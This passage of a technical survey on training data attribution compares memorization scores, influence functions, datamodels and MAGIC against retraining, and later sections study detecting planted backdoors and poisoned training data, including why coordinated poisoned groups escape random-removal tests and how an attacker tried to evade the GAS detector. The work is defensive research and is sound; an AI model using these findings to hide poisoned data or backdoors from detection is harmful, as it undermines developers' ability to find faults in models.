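Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. An influence of 0.15 is more than four standard errors above zero on CIFAR-100, even if the standard error is as large as the bound allows, but it might be only three standard errors above zero on ImageNet.

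Three standard errors would be convincing for one pair chosen in advance, but ImageNet has about 64 million same-class pairs, at least 20 million of which meet the memorization condition. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.049, more than 20,000 of those pairs would pass the influence threshold by chance. Feldman and Zhang found only 1,641 pairs in total, so the real errors must be much smaller than the bound.

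They are smaller partly because the proof uses half of the networks for each of the two accuracies, while the experiment used all of them for both. Treating each prediction as a coin flip with an unknown bias gives a standard error of at most 0.017 for CIFAR-100 and 0.024 for ImageNet. With errors of that size, chance alone should produce less than one false pair on average.

Screening also inflates the estimates, because an estimate just above the threshold is more likely to be too high than too low. To see how much this mattered, Feldman and Zhang ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. The runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared on the other. The list is therefore fairly reliable overall, but a single pair near the threshold may not be. Memorization scores showed almost no such inflation.

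### Test images that depend on one training image

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing equally many images at random. Feldman and Zhang found these high-influence pairs:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
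| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Test images with only one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on only one training image, as the long-tail theory predicts. In most pairs, the training and test images look alike. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, so they reflect how people collected the data more than they reflect rare subpopulations. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs did not come from the same set of photographs.

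Feldman and Zhang then tested the estimates on CIFAR-100 by deleting every training image that appeared in a high-influence pair and training 100 new networks on the rest. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and those images accounted for 2.38 of them, so nearly all the loss occurred where the estimates had predicted. This is strong evidence for the estimates as a group, especially since the images were deleted from the full training set rather than from a 70% subset.

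The choice of behaviour measure matters especially for rare examples. If a training image determines whether a model classifies one of ImageNet's 50,000 test images correctly, its effect on that test image is easy to see. But it changes overall accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, too little to detect with any practical number of retraining runs.

A memorization score also depends on the rest of the training set. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared memorization scores for images from the first ten classes. The same images scored higher when the network was trained on more classes.

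### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster version of their experiment. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and stored its second-to-last layer's outputs for every image. For each random 70% subset, they then trained only a new last layer on the stored outputs. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, from about four hours per network to about 20 seconds.

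The method detected almost no memorized images. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The method still produced 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but the images in most pairs did not look alike.

The last layer had more than 200,000 parameters, so it probably had enough capacity to memorize. But the stored features came from a network that had already trained on every image. That network had learned to place each memorized image close to others of its class, so a new last layer could classify the image correctly without training on it. The accuracies support this explanation. New last layers trained on 70% of the images reached 75.8% on the test set, almost the same as the network trained on everything (75.9%), while whole networks trained on 70% of the images reached only 72.3%.

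Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, distinguish between approximating an effect badly and measuring a different effect. The last-layer experiment measured a different effect: that of removing an image from only the last stage of training, after it had been used in all the earlier ones. Feldman and Zhang actually retrained the last layer, so the result doesn't rely on gradients or inverse curvature.

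If the suspect example helped train the features, any method that holds them fixed will miss the example's effect on them. That includes influence functions computed only for the last layer, however accurate they are. The leverage correction from the previous section would not help, because it corrects only the effect on the last layer.

Becker and colleagues found a related problem in a 12-layer network trained on ImageNet. They gave every training image a random label and tested how well a small classifier could recover it from each layer's activations. Recovering a random label requires information about the individual image. Penalizing this information in the final layer reduced it there but increased it in layers 2 to 6. Someone who looked only at the final layer would have concluded that the network had stopped memorizing.

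However, the last-layer experiment provides little evidence about influence functions computed over all layers. Those include the gradients through which an image shaped the features, so they do not miss that effect. They might still fail because of damping, the low-loss penalty or the quadratic approximation, but Feldman and Zhang did not test that. The experiment also does not show that last layers never memorize. The last layer might have had to memorize the image if the features had come from a network that had never seen it.

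### Large effects are easier to measure

Retraining is a much more dependable reference for memorized examples than K and Søgaard's results on handwritten digits might suggest. Their two sets of leave-one-out effects had a correlation of only 0.043. But suppose networks always classify an image correctly if they trained on it, and 20% of the time if they did not. Twenty networks of each sort would estimate the difference of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.09. By contrast, if networks get an image right 99% of the time and training on it adds only 0.1 percentage points, estimating that effect to within half its size would take nearly 200,000 networks, each trained on 70% of the data.

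The experiment by Kozal and colleagues supports this. For each of 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images, they trained one network without that image, then compared the results with subset estimates from 250 networks. The correlation was 0.76, even though each leave-one-out effect came from a single retraining run. CIFAR-100 has many strongly memorized images, so the real differences between images are large enough to detect despite the noise.

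This advantage disappears when a rare example has copies, since its leave-one-out effect is then close to zero. Copies also lower estimates made from random subsets, but by less. If an image has one exact copy, that copy is missing from 30% of random 70% subsets, so each of the two images would get a score of about 0.3. With four other copies, all four are missing from only 0.8% of subsets, and the score is close to zero.

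Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used 1,000 networks trained on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure how much each image influenced predictions on every image, including itself. They looked for images on which the two largest influences were almost equal. In the clearest case, an image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate in the training data had an influence of 0.6681 on it. They also found that near-duplicates in a language model's training data cut a text's self-influence to about a third, even though the model reproduced such texts more closely. A low memorization score can therefore mean either that the model learned a general pattern or that it memorized several copies. Comparing the influences of all the training examples helps distinguish the two.

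### What datamodels add

Datamodels extend the same experiment. Ilyas and colleagues prove that Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates, given half-size subsets and enough networks, are a rescaled datamodel fitted by ordinary least squares to whether each network got the test image right. Their own datamodels instead predict the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. The margin can shrink before the answer changes, so it reflects partial support that a right-or-wrong measure misses. Datamodels that combined the margin with many more networks and a penalty favouring sparse weights predicted network outputs considerably better than Feldman and Zhang's estimates did.

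Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to look for small groups of training images that support one prediction. For 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they deleted the training images with the largest datamodel weights, retrained, and estimated how many deletions would make networks misclassify the test image on average. About half of the test images needed 250 or fewer deletions, and a fifth needed fewer than 40, or 0.08% of the training set. The best competing method needed more than 600 deletions per image to get a fifth of the test images misclassified. The methods compared included influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity. Further retraining confirmed that the sets chosen using datamodels were large enough to cause misclassification for over 90% of the 300 images. Smaller sets might exist, because testing every possible set is infeasible.

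The size of the random subsets determines which groups a datamodel can find. In the earlier example of ten copies, half-size subsets gave weights that added up to only about 0.02 instead of 1. In subsets containing 10% of the data, the other nine copies are all missing about 39% of the time, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.39. These weights make the group easy to see, but they add up to 3.9, almost four times the true effect. In one of Ilyas and colleagues' examples, a datamodel fitted to 10% subsets found near-duplicates that the half-size version missed. They suggest larger subsets for predictions that depend on a few images, because small subsets usually omit those images and the datamodel attributes their effect to many others. An investigator who doesn't know how many examples caused a fault would need to try several sizes.

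Even with a well-chosen subset size, linear datamodels assume that the effects of training examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits nonlinear datamodels, which can represent groups of examples that matter only in combination. In its retraining experiments, one such model's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the actual outcomes. Reducing the same model to one score per unit of training data and adding up the scores lowered the correlation to 0.386.

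### Cheaper substitutes for the scores

Feldman and Zhang published their scores, and researchers still use them to check measures that need less computation. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares them with a score from a single checkpoint, and *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) compares them with the curvature of the loss. Kozal and colleagues recorded the point in training after which a network always classified each image correctly. Images learned later tended to have higher memorization scores, and the correlation between learning time and the subset estimates was 0.81. Such measures can identify images that a network probably memorized, but they don't show which test images depend on those memorized images.

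*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the long-tail theory on language tasks, measuring memorization with influence functions instead of training thousands of models. Because the study uses influence functions to identify memorized examples, its results can't show whether influence functions are accurate on those examples.

In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) compared fast estimates of influence with the results of retraining. They modelled a network's predictions as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gave them an exact formula for the effect of removing an example. For randomly chosen examples in fully connected networks, the formula matched the effects measured by retraining without each example better than influence functions or TracIn did. It took 40 minutes of processor time,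 compared with 100 hours for retraining.

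## Influence functions checked against retraining in deep networks

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a network of 2,616 parameters and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimates and the results of retraining. Tests on larger networks often gave much lower correlations, and researchers disagreed about whether the estimates or the retraining experiments were the cause.

### Early failures

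Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It classified flowers from the Iris data set, which contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers. They removed influential training flowers one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the changes in loss on one test flower with the influence estimates. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. This fits Rubinstein and Hopkins's finding that a strong penalty made influence functions accurate in logistic regression.

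The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network grew from 8 to 50 units wide, but this result is less certain. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They retrained only the last layer, so this was not an exact replication, but their finding suggests that random variation between runs could explain the decline.

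Basu and colleagues then tested image classifiers. For the 40 handwritten digits with the highest estimated influence on the worst-predicted test image, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in a 50-layer one. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

Their most relevant experiment for rare examples used a small network trained with weight decay on a tenth of the MNIST digits. They compared the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image with another 100 from around the 30th percentile. The estimates agreed well with retraining for the top images, but much less well for the others. This is partly expected, because the lower-ranked images had similar scores, and a little noise is enough to reorder them.

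The result is encouraging for rare examples that an influence function already ranks highly. It provides little evidence about those the function misses, because the top 100 images were selected using the estimates. An influential image with a wrongly low score could appear only in the other group, which contained just 100 of several thousand images.

The retraining measurements were also unreliable on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues chose two test images. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. But the same extra training without removing anything lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

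Epifano and colleagues saw a similar problem on handwritten digits, where the test loss fluctuated during retraining as if the network had left its original minimum. They also pointed out that a rank correlation can hide errors in the size of the estimates. Two of their experiments had a correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates closely matched the true changes in loss in only one.

### What influence functions approximate instead

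Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap.** An influence function describes a small move from the trained parameters, but retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different minimum.
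2. **Proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training then changes the model even if nobody removes anything, as in the ImageNet experiment.
4. **Linearization error.** The estimate extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal.
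5. **Solver error.** In large models, the calculation with the inverse curvature is itself approximate.

Bae and colleagues count only linearization and solver error as real errors. The three gaps reflect a difference in what one is trying to measure. They therefore define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the set of parameters that minimizes

(average change in the model's outputs on the training data) − ε · (loss on the removed example) + (λ/2) · (distance from the trained parameters)²

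Here ε is 1/n for a complete removal and λ is the damping. The change in outputs is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The objective rewards a higher loss on the removed example and penalizes changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters.

To test this, Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits. For each network they removed 20 randomly chosen images, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the true change in test loss. The rank correlations were:

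| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates showed no detectable relationship with the results of retraining from scratch, since correlations of up to about 0.4 can easily arise by chance with only 20 images. They matched the PBRF much better. The three gaps also accounted for most of the mismatch in the other neural networks that Bae and colleagues tried, including a small language model.

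This defence is weaker for rare examples. In a linear regression fitted exactly and without damping, the PBRF equals the true leave-one-out effect, so the influence function's tenfold error on the outlier in the earlier regression is entirely linearization error. Bae and colleagues found this kind of error to be small, but they removed random examples, which usually have low leverage. They also found that it rose sharply when they removed a larger share of the data.

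Whether the PBRF is the right target depends on the question. Bae and colleagues note that it can identify mislabelled examples, which doesn't require predicting the result of retraining. But a developer may want to know whether deleting some documents would keep a fault out of the next model. The PBRF doesn't directly answer that, because it starts from parameters those documents have already shaped and holds the model's other predictions nearly fixed. Feldman and Zhang measured the effects of memorized images by training from scratch, so good agreement with the PBRF doesn't show that influence functions would find the same pairs of images.

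*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later uses the PBRF as the target for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures accuracy against a version of the PBRF for groups of examples rather than against retraining.

### Following an example through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids several of these gaps by following the actual training run. It slightly reduces an example's weight at the step where the model trained on it, and calculates how the resulting change in the parameters passes through every later step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write the estimate for an example used at step s as

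effect of removal ≈ η · qᵀ (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_{s+2}) (I − ηH_{s+1}) g_s

where g_s is the example's gradient at step s, q is the query's gradient at the end of training, η is the step size (which can vary between steps), and each H is the curvature of the loss on a later batch. Each bracket shrinks the change in directions that the later batch constrains.

The formula handles rare examples better than an ordinary influence function does. It uses the gradient from the moment the model trained on an example, so the example doesn't get a low score just because the model soon fitted it well. It also accounts for later training. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, an early document about quantum computing loses influence if many similar documents follow, but keeps it if few do. An ordinary influence function gives identical copies of a document the same score wherever they appeared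 in training.

A document's position in the training order can also matter by itself. Wang and colleagues applied an approximate version of the formula to Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of a large text collection. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, then gradually rose towards the end. A poisoned document in the middle might therefore have less effect than the same document near the end.

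### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative through the whole training run. It trains the model once, then works backwards through the training steps, adding up how each example's weight affected the query through each step. Keeping every intermediate state would take too much storage, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

The expected squared error of any prediction about retraining is the squared error in predicting the average result plus the variance between training runs, which no attribution method can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, which changes the question to how this particular model would have differed without certain examples.

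The method also needs smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must have a nearly proportional effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. One simple remedy is to start the analysis from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but the method then can't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers compute as follows:

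1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the model's output on a query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset or, equivalently, subtracting the scores of those left out.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over queries.

Unless the randomness of training is fixed, the actual output for each subset should be an average over several runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for the noise that remains.

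Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data for ResNet-9, an image classifier. MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the losses correctly.

These results show that a first-order estimate can work very well in deep networks, at least for small random removals from a smooth training run. The poor results of earlier methods therefore do not mean that deep networks are too nonlinear for such estimates. However, MAGIC's score declined when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. The derivative describes the effect of tiny changes around the full training set, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the removal gets larger.

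### Reducing the cost

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less time than the competing methods took, but a thousand queries would take more than a week. Explaining one response from a large language model would take several times the computation of the original training run.

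*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure the influence of every training example on any weighted combination of queries. The paper's two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose a few combinations and estimate the influences on individual queries from them. MAGE is designed to reproduce the influence values, while SPELL is designed to maximize the LDS.

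Chen and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters that they fine-tuned on short stories. For 500 queries and random 1% removals, the linear datamodeling scores were:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other low-compute methods in the comparison but was much less accurate than MAGIC. Each of its backward passes also needs an extra forward pass.

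MAGE had a low overall error but did poorly on queries with small influences. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 passes, its overall relative error was 0.0045, but its average relative error per query was 0.447. A quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the total squared influence, so they dominated the overall figure. MAGE's LDS was 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest influences and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest. MAGIC scored 0.88 on the same low-influence queries, so their influences were predictable.

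An investigator studying one fault may not need a separate influence calculation for each query. If a model gives a hundred harmful responses of the same kind, the investigator can use their average loss as the behaviour measure, and one exact MAGIC pass would cover all of them.

### Training as a random draw

While MAGIC describes one particular model, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The aim is to predict how removing an example would change that distribution. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large data set barely shifts the distribution. This could partly explain the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they retrained from scratch.

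Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function as training continues, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require a convex loss, but it assumes that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the parameters settle quickly into a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

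However, the convergence can be very slow in directions of low curvature, which is where rare examples often have their effect. Near a minimum, with a fixed step size η, the unrolled estimate in a direction of curvature c after t steps is

(g/c) · (1 − (1 − ηc)ᵗ)

The influence function gives the final value of the unrolled estimate, g/c, where c is the curvature. With η = 0.1, the unrolled estimate in a direction of curvature 1 has nearly reached its final value after 100 steps. In a direction of curvature 0.0001, it has reached only a tenth of its final value after 10,000 steps, so an influence function without damping would be about ten times too large.

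In this example, damping of 1/(ηt), or 0.001, would reduce the multiplier from 10,000 to 909, close to the unrolled value of 952. The damping of 0.01 from the earlier example would reduce it to 99, which is far too small. The right amount of damping therefore depends on how long training lasted, and a poor choice distorts the estimates for rare examples most.

The distributional view also captures effects that the LDS misses, because the LDS tests only how well a method predicts changes in the average output across training runs. In a simple regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point moved the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce this variation, and retraining confirmed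 that it did. Such effects matter for rare faults, because the average output might hardly change even if removing some data raised the share of training runs that produced a dangerous model from zero to 5%.

In a revised version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues advise against testing influence functions with fixed randomness. Deleting one example can shift every later example in the training order, and small differences can grow until training ends in a different minimum. MAGIC avoids the shift by keeping the removed example in its batch with a weight of zero, and relies on smooth training to keep small differences from growing.

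### What random removals leave untested

A high LDS is good evidence that a method predicts the effects of random removals, but it may be almost no evidence that the method predicts the effect of removing a particular rare document. Suppose an evaluation retrains 50 models, each without a random 1% of the data. The probability that at least one of them lacks a given document is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Otherwise, all 50 models are trained on the document, and the evaluation contains no information about its effect.

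Chen and colleagues used 300 models for each removal share, which raises the probability to 95%, but each document is still missing from only about three of the 300. Suppose a single document has an enormous effect on a query, and an estimator scores that document zero but scores all the others correctly. The estimator will misrank about three of the 300 outputs. The LDS for that query will typically fall only to about 0.98, however large the document's effect, because a rank correlation ignores size.

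Coordinated groups are even harder to test this way. If the training data contain 250 related documents, removing a random 1% of the data removes 2.5 of them on average. Across 300 such removals, the most related documents removed for any one model will typically be about eight. The chance that a removal includes all 250 is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰.

If a backdoor works as long as at least 100 of 250 poisoned documents remain, it will work in all of these retrained models. An estimator that gives each poisoned document a score of zero will be right about all the random removals but wrong about removing all 250. Computing the derivative exactly, as MAGIC does, would not help, because the derivative is also zero.

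The same thing can happen without such a threshold. If a group of identical outliers has a combined leverage of 0.9, the influence estimate for removing all of them is ten times too small. But if the group has 250 outliers, removing two or three reduces the leverage by only about 0.01, and the estimate for that removal is within about 1% of the true effect.

Larger random removals don't solve the problem, because leaving out a random half of the data would remove about 125 of the 250 documents, and almost never more than 150. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) draws a related distinction for linear regression between stability when random subsets are missing and stability when any k examples are missing, which is a much stricter requirement.

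Hu and colleagues object that the LDS assumes additive effects. This objection applies even to methods that can predict joint effects, because the LDS uses only their individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group gets a score of 1/4, so adding the scores predicts an output of 1/2 for any two groups. But the model succeeds with four of the six possible pairs and fails with the other two.

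Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues tested a coordinated group, so this evidence does not prove that MAGIC, or the versions of it that need less compute, fail on such groups. But removing small random sets of documents can give nearly the same LDS whether the documents in a group contribute independently or can substitute for one another.

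## Planted digits that the model fits too well to notice

Random removals almost never delete a whole coordinated group, so researchers have to plant one to test whether an estimator can find it. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) planted a group that should have been very easy to find. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane", and trained 30 networks on the mixture from different starting weights.

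A network trained on the photographs alone classified handwritten zeros as frogs about as often as airplanes. The networks trained on the mixture classified every test zero as an airplane. The planted zeros clearly caused this, so when a network classifies a new zero as an airplane, an estimator should rank them as the most influential training examples.

For each network, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked a random test image of a zero and ranked the training images with four estimators. The first was influence functions. The second, representer points, uses only the last layer. It multiplies the similarity between the training image's and the test image's inputs to that layer by the slope of the training image's loss. The other two were versions of TracIn. The original scores a training image only at steps whose batch included it, while the checkpoint version, TracInCP, scores every training image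 at every saved checkpoint.

A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.015. Influence functions scored 0.029, representer points 0.030, TracIn 0.140 and TracInCP 0.309. None of the four methods reliably put planted zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

Influence functions may score poorly partly because they estimate the effect of removing one example, and removing one planted zero would probably change very little while 149 others remain. Even exact leave-one-out effects might rank the zeros low, so this result doesn't show that influence functions estimate those effects badly. But TracIn does assign influence to near-copies, so its poor score needs another explanation.

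### Why well-fitted examples get low scores

The explanation is the low-loss penalty. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is a product of two factors:

gradient of the loss = (slope of the loss as the model's output changes) × (gradient of the output with respect to the parameters)

In a two-class classifier, the first factor has size 1 − c, where c is the model's probability for the example's label. When c is close to 1, 1 − c almost equals the loss. An example with a tiny loss therefore has a tiny gradient, unless the second factor is unusually large.

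The median loss on the planted zeros was often several orders of magnitude below that on the photographs, both during training and at the end. A white ring on a black background is much easier to recognize than a frog, and every zero had the same label. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite other research that found networks fit many kinds of planted data with the same high confidence, because the data contain a simple shortcut to the answer.

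Suppose a network gives a planted zero's label a probability of 0.99999 and a frog photograph's label a probability of 0.99. The first factor is 0.00001 for the zero and 0.01 for the photograph. If their second factors are equally long, the photograph's gradient is 1,000 times as long as the zero's. Suppose also that the zero's gradient points in the same direction as the query's, while the photograph's has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with it. The photograph's gradient still has a dot product with the query's gradient ten times as large as the zero's.

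Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a general version of this for models with a single output. If the loss is a smooth, strictly convex function of the output, and is either monotonic or symmetric around zero, then a lower loss always means a smaller slope, because a convex curve gets steeper as it rises. The theorem covers logistic and squared-error losses. With several classes, the ordering usually holds. The theorem concerns only the first factor, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole gradient is shorter.

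The two versions of TracIn partly avoided the penalty because the zeros still had higher losses than the photographs at some early checkpoints. Influence functions and representer points did not, because they use only the final model. A small loss there can understate an example's influence, just as a final residual understates an outlier's pull on a regression line. Garima and colleagues had already seen a sign that the end of training is a poor time to measure influence. On handwritten digits, their step-by-step scores matched scores from a single mid-training checkpoint better than scores from the last checkpoint.

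### Dividing by the gradient's length

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, renormalization, divides each training gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. For TracInCP they also divide the query's gradient by its length, and call the result gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS score = sum over checkpoints of η · (g · q) / (|g| |q|)

This is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, weighted by the step size η and added up over training. Dividing by |q| does not change the ranking at a single checkpoint, because every training example is compared with the same query. Over several checkpoints, the division keeps the total from depending mostly on those where the network still got the query wrong.

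On the planted zeros, renormalization raised the AUPRC of representer points from 0.030 to 0.778. TracIn rose to 0.617, and GAS scored 0.977. All the renormalized methods consistently filled their top five places with handwritten zeros.

Another test supports the low-loss explanation. Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the training gradients in TracInCP by only the first factor of their length, the slope of the loss. The AUPRC was 0.998, even higher than for GAS, so the slope of the loss alone can explain nearly all of TracInCP's failure in this experiment.

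Renormalization alone did not fix influence functions, which reached only 0.215 with it. The approximate inverse curvature may be part of the reason, because it can give some layers far more weight than others. Gradient size also varies across layers. In one set of backdoored image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested a version of renormalization that divides each layer's gradient by its own length, and it often improved influence functions further.

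### Published attacks and ordinary photographs

The zeros were a deliberately crude attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the estimators on four attacks from earlier research, each time starting from a query that the attack had caused the model to get wrong. Averaged over the variants of each attack, the AUPRC scores were:

| Attack | Planted examples | Influence functions | Representer points | TracIn | TracInCP | GAS |
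|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 of about 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Image backdoor | 150 of 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Image poisoning | 50 of 25,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Text poisoning | 50 of about 67,000 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.998 |

Influence functions did well on the speech backdoor, so they don't fail on every planted group. Their worst result was on the text attack against RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. GAS found the poisoned reviews almost perfectly, even when there were only ten, so their rarity did not make them undetectable.

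Hammoudeh and Lowd also computed GAS from the final checkpoint alone, which helps separate the effect of the low-loss penalty from that of lacking information about earlier training. On four of the film reviews, the final checkpoint gave an average AUPRC of 0.95, so the final gradients still pointed in the right directions. On three variants of the image-poisoning attack, it gave about 0.71, compared with 0.91 for all the checkpoints, so the earlier stages of training added information that the final gradients lacked.

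A high AUPRC shows that a method found the planted examples, but not that deleting its top-ranked examples would remove the fault. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by deleting the examples with unusually high GAS scores, retraining, and repeating until the model got the query right. The procedure was bound to succeed on that query eventually, so the informative result is how much clean data it also deleted, which averaged between 0.02% and 0.5%. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Repairing one query also helped on others, cutting the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. When the attacker knew about GAS and tried to evade it, the AUPRC on a reduced version of the image-poisoning attack fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, though this tested just one kind of attack.

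Renormalization also helped with ordinary photographs, but less. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained two-class networks on CIFAR-10 and chose test images that the networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. For each one, they deleted the training images that an estimator ranked highest and trained 20 new models. The better the ranking, the more often the new models should misclassify the test image. Across five pairs of classes, the renormalized versions of influence functions and TracIn did at least as well as the originals, whatever share of the data was deleted. The originals also beat random deletion, so they were still useful despite the low-loss penalty. Representer points did worse than random deletion.

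### Outliers that top every list

If well-fitted examples rank too low, badly fitted ones take their places. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) had already noticed that influence functions often explained very different predictions with the same few training examples, many of them mislabelled or unusual.

One experiment measured this with a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 test digits, influence functions identified the training digit that most supported the model's prediction. The resulting list contained only 2,704 different digits, and the model gave their labels an average probability of just 0.17. A small image network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with 2,279 different images for 10,000 queries.

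Another of their models predicted which language a surname came from. When used to explain why the model classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that it had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". These names have large gradients because the model gets them wrong, and they push it towards answering "Russian" more often. But they reveal little about "Vasyukov" in particular.

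Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, or RelatIF, which asks which example would change the query's loss most for a fixed amount of change to the model. One version measures that change by how far the parameters move:

relative influence = (influence on the query) / |H⁻¹g|

The score therefore depends on the direction of the estimated parameter shift, H⁻¹g, not on its size. The other version divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which limits the change in the model's losses instead.

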